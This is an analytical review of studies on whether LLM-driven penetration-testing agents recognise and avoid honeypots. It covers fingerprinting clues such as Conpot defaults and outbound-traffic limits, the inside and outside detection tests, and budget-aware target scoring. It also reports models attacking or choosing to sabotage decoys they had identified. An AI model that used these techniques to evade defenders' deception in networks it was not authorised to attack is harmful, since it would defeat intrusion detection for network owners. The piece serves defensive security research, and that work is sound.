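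Excluding stalls and hallucinations, PentestGPT recognized 106 of 382 honeypots, or 28 percent. On the three industrial protocols, it reached a verdict on fewer than three in ten honeypots, but labeled roughly four in ten of those correctly. Rouxii, when not told to look for honeypots, recognized 1.4 percent. PentestGPT may simply have been more suspicious, as it was of the genuine SSH servers, and some of its suspicion came from silent ports that its tools could not query.

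Cordeiro and colleagues also checked whether verdicts were grounded, meaning supported by at least one concrete clue. PentestGPT gave no such clue for 15 percent of its verdicts (including those on genuine servers), HackingBuddy for 18 percent, and each version of Rouxii for less than 1 percent.

This measure is less strict than it sounds. For PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, the researchers later reconstructed the clues from the transcripts, and a mistaken clue, such as the supposedly future date, can count as grounding. For Rouxii, ordinary software logged the clues in the test results. The paper gives the same count, 1,232 of 1,237 cases, for verdicts with a clue attached and for cases in which the software found a clue. A grounded verdict from Rouxii therefore shows that a clue was available, but not that the model relied on it.

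### What the 97 percent measures

The instructed agents' prompt contained the labels and a rule that assigned most of them to a verdict. The agents therefore did not have to work out what the clues meant, and a high score partly measures how well a model follows a rule. Every industrial service that Cordeiro and colleagues analyzed in the instructed group had at least one of the decisive fingerprints, so a short conventional program with the same rule could have recognized all of those honeypots.

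Gemma and Qwen applied the rule every time. The DeepSeek model accounted for all 29 misses, 22 of them on Modbus. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* instead uses conventional software to score each machine before the agent decides where to focus its effort.

The experiment also had no genuine industrial devices. In all eleven setups, any industrial service that responded was a honeypot, either Conpot or GasPot. An agent that always answered "honeypot" for those services would have recognized all 864 of them, 86 percent of the honeypots in the study, without a false alarm. Cordeiro and colleagues write that varying the setups keeps an agent from winning by always answering "honeypot", but this is true only for SSH.

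The researchers acknowledge that they have no false-alarm rate for industrial equipment, and argue that this does not affect the recognition rate because they knew which services were fake. The rate does correctly count how often agents recognized fake services. But without genuine devices for comparison, it does not show that the agents could tell fake equipment from real.

Some of the rules would probably fail outside the laboratory. The Modbus rule labels a device a honeypot if it reports a certain manufacturer and product line. Both are real, so genuine controllers from that manufacturer could also trigger the rule. One rule for the tank gauge treats the device as suspicious if it accepts a change from a visitor who has not logged in. But elsewhere in the paper, Cordeiro and colleagues describe such weak protection as realistic for old equipment of this kind.

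The study measured both recognition and false alarms only for SSH. The instructed agents raised one false alarm in 142 verdicts on genuine servers, the 0.7 percent given in the paper's summary. The uninstructed agents raised 7 in 142, or 4.9 percent. Across all 288 SSH services, including both honeypots and genuine servers, the uninstructed agents were right about 81 percent of the time and the instructed agents about 98 percent. This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the jump from 19 to 97 percent.

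In the earlier example of a network where 5 of 100 machines are decoys, a "honeypot" verdict from an agent with the uninstructed agents' SSH error rates would be correct only 42 percent of the time:

P(honeypot | verdict) = (0.05 × 0.68) / (0.05 × 0.68 + 0.95 × 0.049) ≈ 0.42

The figure would be 88 percent with the instructed agents' rates. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm, and the data are also compatible with a true rate of 3 percent.

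The genuine server was also an easy case. It ran from a standard software image and matched the rule's description of a real server as one that accepts a common password but rejects an invented account. The rule also lists outdated software and outdated encryption as signs of a honeypot. A neglected real server could have both, but the experiment did not include one.

### Framing or knowledge?

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits recognition, because both groups had nearly the same clues available. On the industrial services, including Conpot's web page, the decisive fingerprints appeared in 853 of 857 cases in the uninstructed group and in all 861 cases in the instructed group. Yet the uninstructed group recognized 11 percent of these honeypots, while the instructed group recognized 97 percent.

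This is good evidence that having a clue in the text is not enough. But the instructed agents also received more information, because they were told which details were fingerprints and what each one meant. An expert who knows Conpot's default names knows more than someone else reading the same screen. Cordeiro and colleagues' phrase "a knowledge gap in the LLMs" therefore describes the result better than "framing", which suggests that both groups received the same information in different words. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, also summarize the result more cautiously, as one for open-source honeypots and a prompt with specific clues.

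To test the effect of framing, researchers would need at least one more group of agents, warned that honeypots might be present but given no fingerprints or rule. If those agents also recognized most of the honeypots, the warning would have been enough. If they stayed near 19 percent, or became suspicious of everything, they would have needed the fingerprints and rule. Cordeiro and colleagues did give a bare warning in one follow-up question, but only after the agents had given their verdicts, and the question was about what the agent would do next.

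To recognize a honeypot, an agent has to run a test that can expose it and then understand the result. The difference between the two Rouxii groups concerns only the second step, because Rouxii supplied the evidence to both. The experiment therefore cannot show that evidence is unimportant, and results from the other frameworks suggest that it matters a great deal. Without instructions about honeypots, Gemma recognized all the SSH honeypots in Rouxii, but only 6 percent in PentestGPT and 2 percent in HackingBuddy.

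### From small open models to frontier models

The three models are far less capable than the best current models. Gemma scores 4 on Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index (*Gemma 4 31B*), where the median for open models of similar size is 10. Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 50, although the two scores may come from different versions of the index.

The DeepSeek model is a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning text from R1, not the full DeepSeek-R1. It is listed this way in the catalogue of Ollama, the software Cordeiro and colleagues used to run their models. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about these smaller versions in January 2025, more than a year and a half before the study appeared. Qwen3.6 27B is a stronger model for its size. Alibaba Cloud says it beats a predecessor with 397 billion parameters on every major coding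 benchmark.

Results for the best open models may not apply to these three. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in October 2026 at six to seven months. Both estimates concern leading open models from the GLM or DeepSeek families. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within about a year, but that finding concerned general performance, not honeypots.

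The study does not show whether recognition improves with a model's general ability. The DeepSeek model, the oldest of the three, had the highest recognition rate without instructions, at 26 percent, compared with 16 percent for Qwen and 14 percent for Gemma. Its lead came entirely from Conpot's web page. It also had by far the most false alarms in HackingBuddy. The three models differ in age, maker and training, so their results don't establish a trend that could be extended to larger models.

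Given the list, two small models applied the rule perfectly, so a frontier model probably would too. The 19 percent is much less informative about frontier models. Larger models usually remember more obscure facts and might know Conpot's default names without help. They might also think of trying an invented account themselves, which would remove some of the advantage that Rouxii's fixed tests gave the small models. Cordeiro and colleagues make no claim about how commercial models would score.

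*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, makes a broader comparison, between 10,962 decisions by 21 models from ten providers and those of 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. Even if a model identifies a trap, it may still attack it.

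## Does an agent that recognizes a decoy leave it alone?

Researchers at Horizon3.ai gave 21 language models a written test. When a model called an item a trap in its reasoning, the model still marked that item for attack 73 percent of the time, which the researchers call the recognition–action gap. If the gap also exists in live networks, an agent can recognize a decoy and set it off anyway. But the models only marked lines of text and lost nothing by marking a trap. In a live test by Tracebit, agents abandoned real targets because a planted report had described them as decoys.

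The written test comes from a study of people. Another study examined how people attack a live network when they suspect deception. Both help us judge how unusual the models' behavior is.

### People and written traps

In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) tested how attractive various decoys are without building them. They showed 47 people short texts of the kind an attacker sees while exploring a system, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants could mark each line "exploit" if they wanted to examine or attack what was on it, mark it "trap" if they definitely wanted to avoid it, or leave it unmarked.

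Of the 174 texts, 80 were neutral, 23 showed a genuine weakness and 71 contained bait. An answer counted as taking the bait if it placed at least one exploit mark on a planted line. Participants took the bait in 37 percent of their answers, marked it as a trap in 15 percent and did neither in the rest.

Twelve participants were hacking-contest players and 35 were security professionals, most of whom build security products. They knew that some texts contained traps, but they never learned whether their marks were right, and there was no penalty for hitting a trap. Some said afterwards that they had thought it "better [to] mark too much than too little". They placed at least one exploit mark in 44 percent of their answers to neutral texts.

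The participants' suspicions were not very reliable either. They marked something as a trap in 9 percent of answers to neutral texts. Two of the three lines they most often marked as traps were jokes about penguins in web server replies, which the researchers had not planted as bait. Participants took the file name passwords.txt in 46 percent of answers and marked it as a trap in 49 percent.

Bait also distracted people from genuine weaknesses. For five kinds of bait, the researchers compared 216 pairs of answers, in which the same person saw the same weakness with and without bait beside it. Participants marked the weakness 87 times without bait and 68 times with it:

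relative risk = 68 / 87 ≈ 0.78

This is a reduction of 22 percent. The effect was statistically significant for all five kinds together, but for only two of them individually.

A trap mark in Honeyquest means that the participant both recognized a trap and would avoid it. A participant who suspected a trap but wanted to try it anyway would have placed an exploit mark and been counted as fooled. The study therefore cannot show how often people attack traps they have recognized.

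### Warned people in a live network

In *The Tularosa Study*, more than 130 professional red-teamers, who test security by attacking networks, attacked a simulated company network. The study independently varied whether the network contained decoys and whether participants were warned that it might contain deception. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the results of 123 participants.

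Each participant attacked a separate copy of the network, which contained 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the copy also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly like real machines but resisted every attack. Only one of the 60 participants who faced decoys correctly identified any of them. That participant also mistook several real machines for fakes and reported that every machine "seemed like it could be a honeypot".

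The warning nevertheless changed what people did. One measure of progress was how often participants used a well-known exploit against real machines. The researchers counted the alerts that these attempts would have raised in ordinary intrusion-detection software:

| Average alerts per participant | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Network without decoys | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| Network with decoys | 2.90 | 0.87 |

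The warned participants in the network with decoys made the least progress. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the study as evidence that awareness of deception is enough to change an attacker's behavior. But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that the warning had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys, although some participants in that group blamed their failures on deception that did not exist.

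The warning did not keep people away from decoys. Warned participants first touched one after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, and they chose about twice as many decoys as targets in a common attack tool. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many of them were searching for the deception, and one participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

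At later stages, however, only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 others. The researchers attribute this to slower progress rather than avoidance, because warned participants kept setting off decoy alerts throughout the day. Warned participants also took longer to choose their first real target (175 minutes versus 129), though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

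These people knew they were in an exercise. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues caution that some may have felt little need to be careful because getting caught had no real consequences. The experiments with models have the same problem.

### The Honeyquest texts, given to models

In 2026, Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai gave the 174 Honeyquest texts to 21 models and reported the results in a preprint, *Honeyquest for LLMs*. The figures below come from the company's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers*. Horizon3.ai sells NodeZero, an automated security-testing platform, so it benefits when companies worry about AI attackers.

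The study's 10,962 decisions are exactly three times 21 × 174, so each model probably answered every text three times. The models took the bait in 78.5 percent of cases, about twice as often as people, and the difference appeared in all four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Example of bait | Models took the bait | People took the bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of files | A file with a tempting name | 82% | 42% |
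| Web server settings | A path to a fake administrator page | 87% | 54% |
| Web server's reply | A fake developer token | 84% | 36% |
| Requests sent by a website | A fake password in an address | 70% | 30% |
| All | | 78.5% | 37% |

Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest rate, at 61 percent. Four models reached 92 percent, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The white paper *Hacking the Hackers* exaggerates the difference between models and people in two places. It says all 21 models took bait more often than "the best human attackers", but the human rate of 37 percent is an average over all 47 participants, most of whom were not professional attackers. It also says models took obvious credential bait 83 to 100 percent of the time, while people "recognize the same bait 46–66%". In the original results, those are the percentages of answers in which people took such bait, which is still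 less often than the models did.

According to the white paper, when a model had expressed suspicion of a trap, it still attacked the trap in 73.4 percent of cases and avoided it in only 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning but took the bait 73 percent of the time. That was slightly more often than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which named a trap in only 10 percent of its reasoning and took the bait 68 percent of the time.

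Prinos, Brush and Denton found that frontier models named traps more often than any other group but still attacked them. They had expected smarter models to avoid obvious bait. Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation between naming traps and attacking them (rank correlation 0.08, p = 0.73).

Newer models within the same family show some hints of improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 took the bait 92, 77 and 73 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 took it 82 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 took it 72 percent. But Foundation-Sec, a small model specialized in security, took it only 63 percent of the time, so general ability cannot fully explain the differences.

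### What counts as naming a trap?

The 73.4 percent figure depends on how the researchers decided that a model had recognized a trap, which the white paper does not explain. In the paper's clearest example of a model choosing a trap it had recognized, the model looks at a file called passwords.txt, writes "This is an obvious honeypot", and marks the file for attack.

The white paper illustrates the gap with three more quotations, but none is as clear. Claude Opus 4.8 marked a planted weakness after writing, "Nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait." It had not recognized the trap, but a simple search for words such as "bait" would count this answer as recognition.

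In another example, Kimi K2.5 called two lines of a web server's reply decoys and attacked a third, which was also bait, without expressing any suspicion of it. In the last example, Claude Opus 4.7 considered a very old version of web server software "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". Kahlhofer and colleagues had listed this version among the genuine weaknesses, so the model had chosen correctly by the rules of the original questionnaire.

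Three selected quotations do not show how often such cases occur. The white paper also does not report how often models named traps in texts that had none. This omission matters especially for Opus 4.8, because if it mentions possible traps in nearly every text, its 98 percent reflects that habit and is weak evidence that it can tell bait from genuine material.

If the scoring is sound, however, the gap in Opus 4.8 must be large. A model that names a trap in 98 percent of the texts with bait and attacks in 73 percent must do both in at least 71 percent:

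0.98 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.71

The white paper overstates its findings when it concludes that recognition reveals "essentially nothing" about whether a model will resist a trap. The correlation compares the averages of different models, so it does not show whether a given model is more careful with the bait it recognizes than with the bait it misses. With only 21 models, the data are also compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation (about −0.4) to a moderate positive one (about 0.5).

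The overall figures even suggest that suspicion had some effect. Models attacked 73.4 percent of the time after naming a trap and 78.5 percent of the time overall, so they must have attacked more than 78.5 percent of the time when they had not named one. Suppose they named a trap in half of the cases. The attack rate q in the other half would follow from

0.785 = 0.5 × 0.734 + 0.5 × q

which gives q ≈ 0.84. Suspicion would then go with a drop of about ten percentage points. This assumes that both percentages cover the same answers, and the drop might come from differences among the models or the kinds of bait. In any case, most suspicious answers still ended in an attack.

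### Why would a model attack a trap it has named?

One reason may be that an exploit mark in the Honeyquest questionnaire has no penalty, since it raises no alarm and uses up no resources. A real attacker who touches a decoy may lose access to the network, and wastes time even if the mistake goes unnoticed. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* gives limited resources as a reason for an attacker to avoid suspected honeypots.

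Without a penalty, attacking can be reasonable even when the model thinks a trap is likely. Let p be the probability that an asset is a trap, V the value of attacking it if it is genuine, and C the cost of touching it if it is a trap. Attacking pays on average if

(1 − p) × V > p × C, which is the same as p < V / (V + C)

If touching a trap brings no loss (C = 0), attacking is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the target is a trap, is below 1. If the loss equals the gain from a genuine target, the attacker should stop once p reaches 50 percent. If the loss is nine times the gain, the limit is 10 percent. A model that considers a file 80 percent likely to be a trap could therefore reasonably mark it in the questionnaire and avoid it in a network with a defender.

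This calculation also allows for a second explanation, that the models suspected a trap but considered other possibilities too. Opus 4.7's remark about the old software is an example. Kahlhofer and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot tell a genuine weakness from bait using their texts alone, so they did not grade people on telling the two apart. A model's reasoning may mention a trap and still give it a low probability. Asking the models for a probability before they answered would show how strong their suspicions were.

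The task may also encourage models to mark too much, because it asks an attacker to point out promising targets, and a model that tries to be thorough will find many. Consistent with this, models marked genuine weaknesses 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people. But the models marked bait at almost exactly the same rate, whereas people marked genuine weaknesses slightly more often than bait.

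This tendency can raise the measured rate of taking the bait, because an answer that marks every line always counts as taking it. Kahlhofer and colleagues noted this but considered it harmless because people marked every line in only 0.19 percent of their answers. The white paper does not report how many lines the models marked, or how often they attacked something in the 80 neutral texts. Those figures could show whether the models are drawn to bait in particular or will attack anything.

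The models' heavy marking could also explain why bait did not distract them. They marked genuine weaknesses 9.9 percent more often when bait was present, a difference that was not statistically significant. The white paper attributes this to an AI attacker working in parallel and taking both the bait and the real target. But the models in this test carried out no attacks. They could mark both lines without penalty, and they were not in a hurry like the human participants, whose median answer took 19 seconds.

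The remaining possibility is that models fail to act on what they know. The passwords.txt answer fits this explanation best, because the model expressed no doubt and could have marked the file as a trap on the questionnaire. But the model may have used the exploit mark only to note that the file deserved attention.

The absence of a penalty cannot fully explain why the models took the bait, because people faced no penalty either and took half as much. People may have been cautious out of habit from their work, or they may have overlooked more lines. To tell whether a model is failing to act on what it knows or taking a reasonable gamble, researchers would have to give it the same texts with and without a stated penalty for hitting a trap. The model would be failing to act on its knowledge if it kept attacking traps it had named despite the penalty.

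### The question changes the answer

Cordeiro and colleagues found much lower attack rates with a different question. At the end of each run with their agent Rouxii, they told the model that honeypots were present and asked what it would do next. When the model had already called a target a honeypot, it still recommended an attack in 27 percent of cases without special instructions (53 of 196) and in 21 percent with instructions about honeypots (225 of 1,072). The 21 percent is approximate because the paper elsewhere reports only 980 honeypot verdicts for the group with instructions.

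An attack on a recognized honeypot could be deliberate in this experiment, which tested whether agents would sabotage honeypots and listed sabotage as a separate answer. A model that chose this answer had identified the target as a honeypot and was trying to damage it, so these cases are poor evidence that agents recognize decoys but fail to act on that recognition.

The warning also made some models more cautious. Cordeiro and colleagues asked the models for their next step, first without a warning and then with one. The uninstructed models switched to avoidance for 23 percent of the targets they had first chosen to attack, and the instructed models did so for 40 percent. Those targets included genuine services, so some of this caution was misplaced. Still, the models changed their plans in response to suspicion when the question offered avoidance as an option.

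At another point in the run, the framework prompted the models to decide whether to sabotage a honeypot they had detected. The instructed models chose to do so in 655 of 663 cases, or 99 percent, and the uninstructed ones in 140 of 195, or 72 percent. So the instructed models recommended attacking a recognized honeypot about a fifth of the time or nearly always, depending on the prompt. Other rates from a single fixed prompt, like the 73.4 percent, may also depend on the prompt's wording.

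### From marks on a page to actions in a network

*Honeyquest for LLMs* used a single fixed prompt. As hrbrmstr (2026) explains in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a blog post about the preprint, each model answered in one turn, without tools or memory. Prinos, Brush and Denton wanted to test the models' judgment separately from the planning and tool use of a working agent, and they call for further tests of whether the pattern holds in live attacks.

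Results from the original questionnaire, Honeyquest, can be compared with the behavior of real attackers in a few cases. Earlier researchers had placed six bait files on public file-hosting services and recorded attempts to download them. Kahlhofer and colleagues reused three of the file names. Download attempts for those files had been 22, 9 and 5 percent, while Honeyquest participants took them in 51, 43 and 17 percent of their answers. The order was the same, but the rates were much higher in the questionnaire. The two sets of percentages don't measure quite the same thing, and three files are very few, but the results suggest that a written test is better for ranking bait than for predicting how often somebody will touch it.

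One reason is that the questionnaire shows the bait to every participant, whereas an agent in a network may never encounter it. The 78.5 percent is therefore comparable at most to the chance that an agent touches a decoy it has already encountered.

An exploit mark on the questionnaire can also stand for very different actions, such as opening passwords.txt or trying a password from it. Depending on where the defender put the alarm, opening the file may not set it off.

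Live experiments show that agents can avoid what they believe is a trap. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes how researchers planted a fake security report in a cloud environment. The report labeled genuine targets as decoys. Four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber and versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

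In these runs, a false belief about decoys strongly affected what agents did. But the agents were acting on a definite answer from the report rather than a vague suspicion of their own. Tracebit tested seven models but gives this result for only four, so other models may have been harder to mislead.

Tracebit reports that in its earlier live test with ten models, an agent that knew it might face deception was significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Brucato (2026) writes in *Webinar*, an announcement of a talk about that test, that a warning can "dramatically cut full compromise". hrbrmstr sees a conflict between this finding and the questionnaire, in which models took the bait even though their task was to look for traps.

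The two results may be compatible, because Tracebit measured the warning's effect on how much damage an agent did, while the questionnaire measured how often a model chose the bait. In the Tularosa study, the warned participants made the least progress and set off the most decoy alerts. An agent could likewise become less successful after a warning without getting better at avoiding decoys.

The questionnaire also leaves out what a suspicious agent can do before it acts. A model that sees a single list of files has to judge passwords.txt by its name and the few details beside it. In a working network, it could check whether other documents mention the same accounts, look for another route, or leave the file alone unless everything else fails.

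## How much can an agent tell before it enters a machine, and how much only afterwards?

In an experiment at Pennsylvania State University, an AI agent's detection tools identified half of the honeypots from outside and all of them once the agent had broken in. The result after entry depended on a network restriction that applied only to the honeypots. An agent that recognizes a honeypot only after entry may also have already triggered an alert, because many honeypots raise one as soon as somebody tries to log in.

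Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues describe the experiment in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, where they treat honeypots as a budgeting problem. Every command an agent tries costs model fees, and money spent on a fake machine can't be spent on a real one.

### Twenty machines and two tests

The researchers built an isolated network of 20 machines that all appeared vulnerable. Twelve were real practice machines with deliberate security holes, and the other eight were honeypots. Most of the honeypots were well-known open-source programs that imitate remote logins or web pages, including two configurations of Cowrie.

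The agent ran on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025. It had to break into as many real machines as possible before its model fees reached a limit of between $1 and $5. Nobody told it which machines were honeypots, but it could call two detection tools.

The outside test needs no login. It builds on Vetterl and Clayton's fingerprinting method and rejects a machine only if two separate probes both indicate a honeypot.

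The inside test starts once the agent can run commands on the machine. It checks whether the machine behaves like a working operating system, for example whether the effects of one command are still there when the next one runs. If the machine passes, the test then checks whether the machine can send data to a collector, a computer the researchers placed elsewhere in the network.

| Test | Honeypots identified | Genuine machines wrongly rejected |
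|---|---|---|
| Greeting message only, before entry | 3 of 8 | 1 of 12 |
| Outside test | 4 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Inside test | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

These numbers are small. Twelve genuine machines without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20 percent.

### What the outside test leaves behind

The outside test removed 4 honeypots and left 16 machines, of which 4 were honeypots. An agent that picks one of these at random gets a honeypot one time in four:

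4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

Xie and colleagues report exactly this false-entry rate. Without any screening it would be 8 in 20, or 0.40.

The agent's first choices could be better than random, because the outside test also gives each remaining machine a score. The three machines with the highest scores were all genuine, while three random picks would include 2.25 genuine ones on average. Ranking by the severity of known security holes did worse than chance, with 1.88 genuine machines in the top three, possibly because honeypots advertise severe holes to attract attackers.

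The figure of one in four applies only to a network in which 40 percent of the machines are honeypots. If h is the share of honeypots before screening, and the test again catches half of them without rejecting a genuine machine, the share afterwards is

0.5h / (0.5h + 1 − h) = h / (2 − h)

Decoys probably make up much less than 40 percent of the machines inside most companies. Fortinet's *Network topology best practices*, a guide for customers of its decoy product, recommends two to four decoys for each network segment of employee computers and five to seven for a segment in a data center. In a segment of 100 machines, that would be 2 to 7 percent.

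On the public internet, decoys can outnumber real machines. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines counted about 236,000 honeypots and 4,200 apparently real servers among machines that appeared to run Confluence, a program for company wikis. The table also uses the estimate by Mladenov and colleagues for industrial devices.

| Setting | Honeypots before screening | Honeypots after screening |
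|---|---|---|
| Company network with 5 decoys among 100 machines | 5% | 3% |
| Apparent industrial devices on the internet | 15–25% | 8–14% |
| Penn State experiment | 40% | 25% |
| Apparent Confluence servers on the internet | 98% | 97% |

A test that misses half the honeypots is nearly useless in the last case. But a clue that fits a particular group of decoys can work far better than a general test. Baines removed almost all the false Confluence servers by filtering results from a search engine for internet-connected machines. This worked partly because many of the decoys shared an identifier that should differ for each visitor. An attacker could do the same without contacting any of the machines. But Baines had no independent check, and acknowledged that the remaining 4,200 servers might include some very good honeypots.

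In the company network, false alarms would be the bigger problem. At the error rates of the greeting-only test, an agent there would discard about eight genuine machines along with two decoys.

### Why the inside test was perfect

The inside test classified all 16 cases correctly, but the researchers had configured the network so that genuine machines could send data to the collector and honeypots could not. The last step of the test therefore detected the restriction itself. Xie and colleagues state this assumption and limit their result to cases where it holds.

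The assumption has some basis in practice. According to *NoSEBrEaK*, a 2004 paper on detecting networks of honeypots, most operators limit outgoing traffic because they fear liability if an intruder uses a honeypot to attack somebody else, and intruders can recognize the honeypot by these limits. Honeypots that use a language model to imitate a machine would also fail the test because, as Bridges and colleagues point out, they cannot generate real network traffic.

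Many companies also restrict outgoing traffic from their real servers. The inside test requires a machine to pass both steps, so it would label a real server behind a strict firewall a honeypot, even if its commands looked normal. A honeypot with a real operating system would also pass if its owner let some traffic out. In a test network, evaluators can remove this clue by applying the same outgoing traffic rules to decoys and targets.

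The study doesn't report how many honeypots failed on their commands alone. That number would show what an agent can learn inside a machine when the network provides no clues. A simpler stopping rule, which the paper doesn't describe in detail, ended the attack on only half of the honeypots.

The 16 cases also have problems. Eight were entries into genuine machines, but the agent could break into only four of the twelve, so some of the eight were probably repeat visits. The paper reports an AUC of 0.98 for the inside test, which means a randomly chosen genuine machine has a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honeypot. If one cutoff separated the two groups perfectly, the AUC would be 1, so the perfect separation and the AUC of 0.98 cannot describe the same 16 scores.

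Some evidence appears only on a second visit, so an agent that finishes its attack in a single session never sees it. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, note that conventional honeypots often present a fresh system each time. An intruder who returns may find that uploaded tools are gone and the machine's cryptographic key has changed.

### How the agent chose its targets

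After the outside test, the Penn State agent gave each remaining machine an entry score. In words, the score is the likelihood that the machine is genuine times its value, minus the likelihood that it is fake times the cost of entering a fake:

score = b × V − (1 − b) × P

Here b is the outside test's score, from 0 to 1. V is the severity of the machine's known security hole on the same scale, used as a stand-in for the machine's value. P is the cost of a mistaken entry. The agent then subtracted a penalty that grew with the money it had already spent on each machine, and attacked the machine with the highest result.

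The researchers set P to 0.438 because the agent had spent an average of $0.438 on each honeypot under the simpler stopping rule. At this value, the penalty for a mistake hardly ever keeps the agent out of a machine. Every machine that passes the outside test has a b of at least 0.5, so its score before the spending penalty is positive whenever V is above 0.438, or about 4.4 on the usual ten-point severity scale. For most serious security holes, P can therefore change only the order in which the agent attacks machines.

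Xie and colleagues also caution that b is not a calibrated probability. A b of 0.5 means the machine's replies resemble both groups equally, whatever the share of honeypots in the network. If 5 percent of the machines are decoys, a machine with that score is still very likely genuine, and the formula undervalues it.

Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, use game theory to study an attacker who knows how common honeypots are but cannot tell which machines they are. In their example, the attacker gains 15 from attacking a genuine machine and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot. By the same calculation as for a suspected trap in the Honeyquest texts, attacking is worthwhile on average until honeypots make up 15 / (15 + 22), or about 41 percent, of the network. Above that share, the attacker does best to attack nothing. If the attacker could first use a test that ruled out half of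 the honeypots and no genuine machines, the defender would have to raise the share to about 58 percent to deter an attack.

A less accurate test can also help the defender. Pawlick and Zhu gave the attacker a test that flags 80 percent of disguised honeypots but also half of the genuine machines. The attacker always gained from the test, and the defender gained too when honeypots made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of the network. In that range, the attacker would have attacked every machine without the test, but its false alarms presumably led the attacker to spare many genuine ones.

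### Results under a budget

Xie and colleagues compared their full policy, which used both tests and the entry score, with two simpler ones. One picked a machine at random for each attempt, and the other gave every machine an equal share of the budget. They ran each policy three times at each budget. The table shows the average number of genuine machines the agent broke into and confirmed, with the reported share of honeypots it entered in parentheses.

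| Budget | Random choice | Equal shares | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 (38%) | 0.33 (63%) | 0.33 (33%) |
| $2 | 1.33 (41%) | 1.00 (63%) | 1.33 (27%) |
| $3 | 1.66 (58%) | 1.66 (63%) | 2.33 (41%) |
| $4 | 1.66 (58%) | 2.33 (63%) | 2.66 (58%) |
| $5 | 2.33 (58%) | 3.00 (63%) | 3.66 (58%) |

At $5, the full policy confirmed 11 genuine machines over three runs, compared with 9 for equal shares and 7 for random choice. The maximum was 12, because the agent could break into only four machines per run. The reported averages and spreads imply that the full policy confirmed 4, 4 and 3 machines, and equal shares confirmed 3 each time. If these two policies were equally good, a lead this large would still occur by chance in one comparison out of five.

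Avoiding honeypots also explains little of the lead at $5. The full policy spent $0.18 on them, random choice $0.20 and equal shares $0.23, a difference of at most 5 cents out of $5. Random choice spent only about 4 cents per honeypot, roughly what the agent spends when it stops because of the inside test. The simpler policies therefore probably had the inside test too. If so, the comparison doesn't show what an agent without detection tools would have achieved.

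When the researchers removed one component at a time, the agent at $5 confirmed 3.33 machines without the outside test and 2.66 without the inside test, but only 0.33 without the spending penalty. Without that penalty, it kept spending on the same machines. The outside test did save money, since the amount wasted on honeypots rose from $0.18 to $0.61 without it.

It is less clear how many honeypots the full policy avoided. With budgets of $4 and $5, its entry rate rose to 58 percent, the same as random choice. The researchers attribute the rise to the larger budget, which lets the agent work through more of the remaining machines. They define the rate as a share of the honeypots that survive screening, so 58 percent would mean that the agent entered two or three of the four that the outside test missed. But the reported spread between runs, 6 percentage points, is too small for counts out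 of four. It fits counts of four or five out of all eight, which would mean that the agent sometimes entered a honeypot that the outside test should have rejected.

Ordinary software did the detecting and o3-mini received its output, so none of these results measures the model's own judgment, which Cordeiro and colleagues tested. The Penn State tools also had an easy task in one respect, because some of the machines used to evaluate the outside test came from the same honeypot families as those used to develop it, though the machines themselves were different. A decoy that a company built for itself would not belong to any of those families.

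### What a mistaken entry costs

With the inside test, the agent lost an average of $0.042 on each honeypot it entered, 92 percent less than the $0.50 it would have lost if it never stopped. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues argue that defenders should judge a decoy by how much it costs attackers relative to what it costs to run. By that standard, the inside test removed most of the honeypots' value.

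But these amounts include only model fees. The defenders in the experiment were passive, so an alert had no consequences for the agent. In a monitored network, the alert may come before the agent can test the machine from inside. OpenCanary's *Configuration* page lists the events that trigger an alert from each of its fake services. Most of the services that ask for a password report any login attempt, successful or not. One service reports any connection, and an optional module reports port scans.

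Checking from outside whether a machine is a decoy can set off an alarm. Thinkst Canary's *Detecting Honeypot Scanners* describes an alert for such checks. Fingerprinting tools send messages that ordinary visitors have no reason to send, so the decoy can detect the tool. The page names only one tool that the alert covers so far. An agent that writes its own test might escape the alert, but even an ordinary connection may be enough to reveal an intruder.

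A defender can also cut off an agent's access before the agent has time to test the machine from inside. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an attacking program logged in to an OpenCanary honeypot and then requested real data. The system refused the request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, although the program held a valid key.
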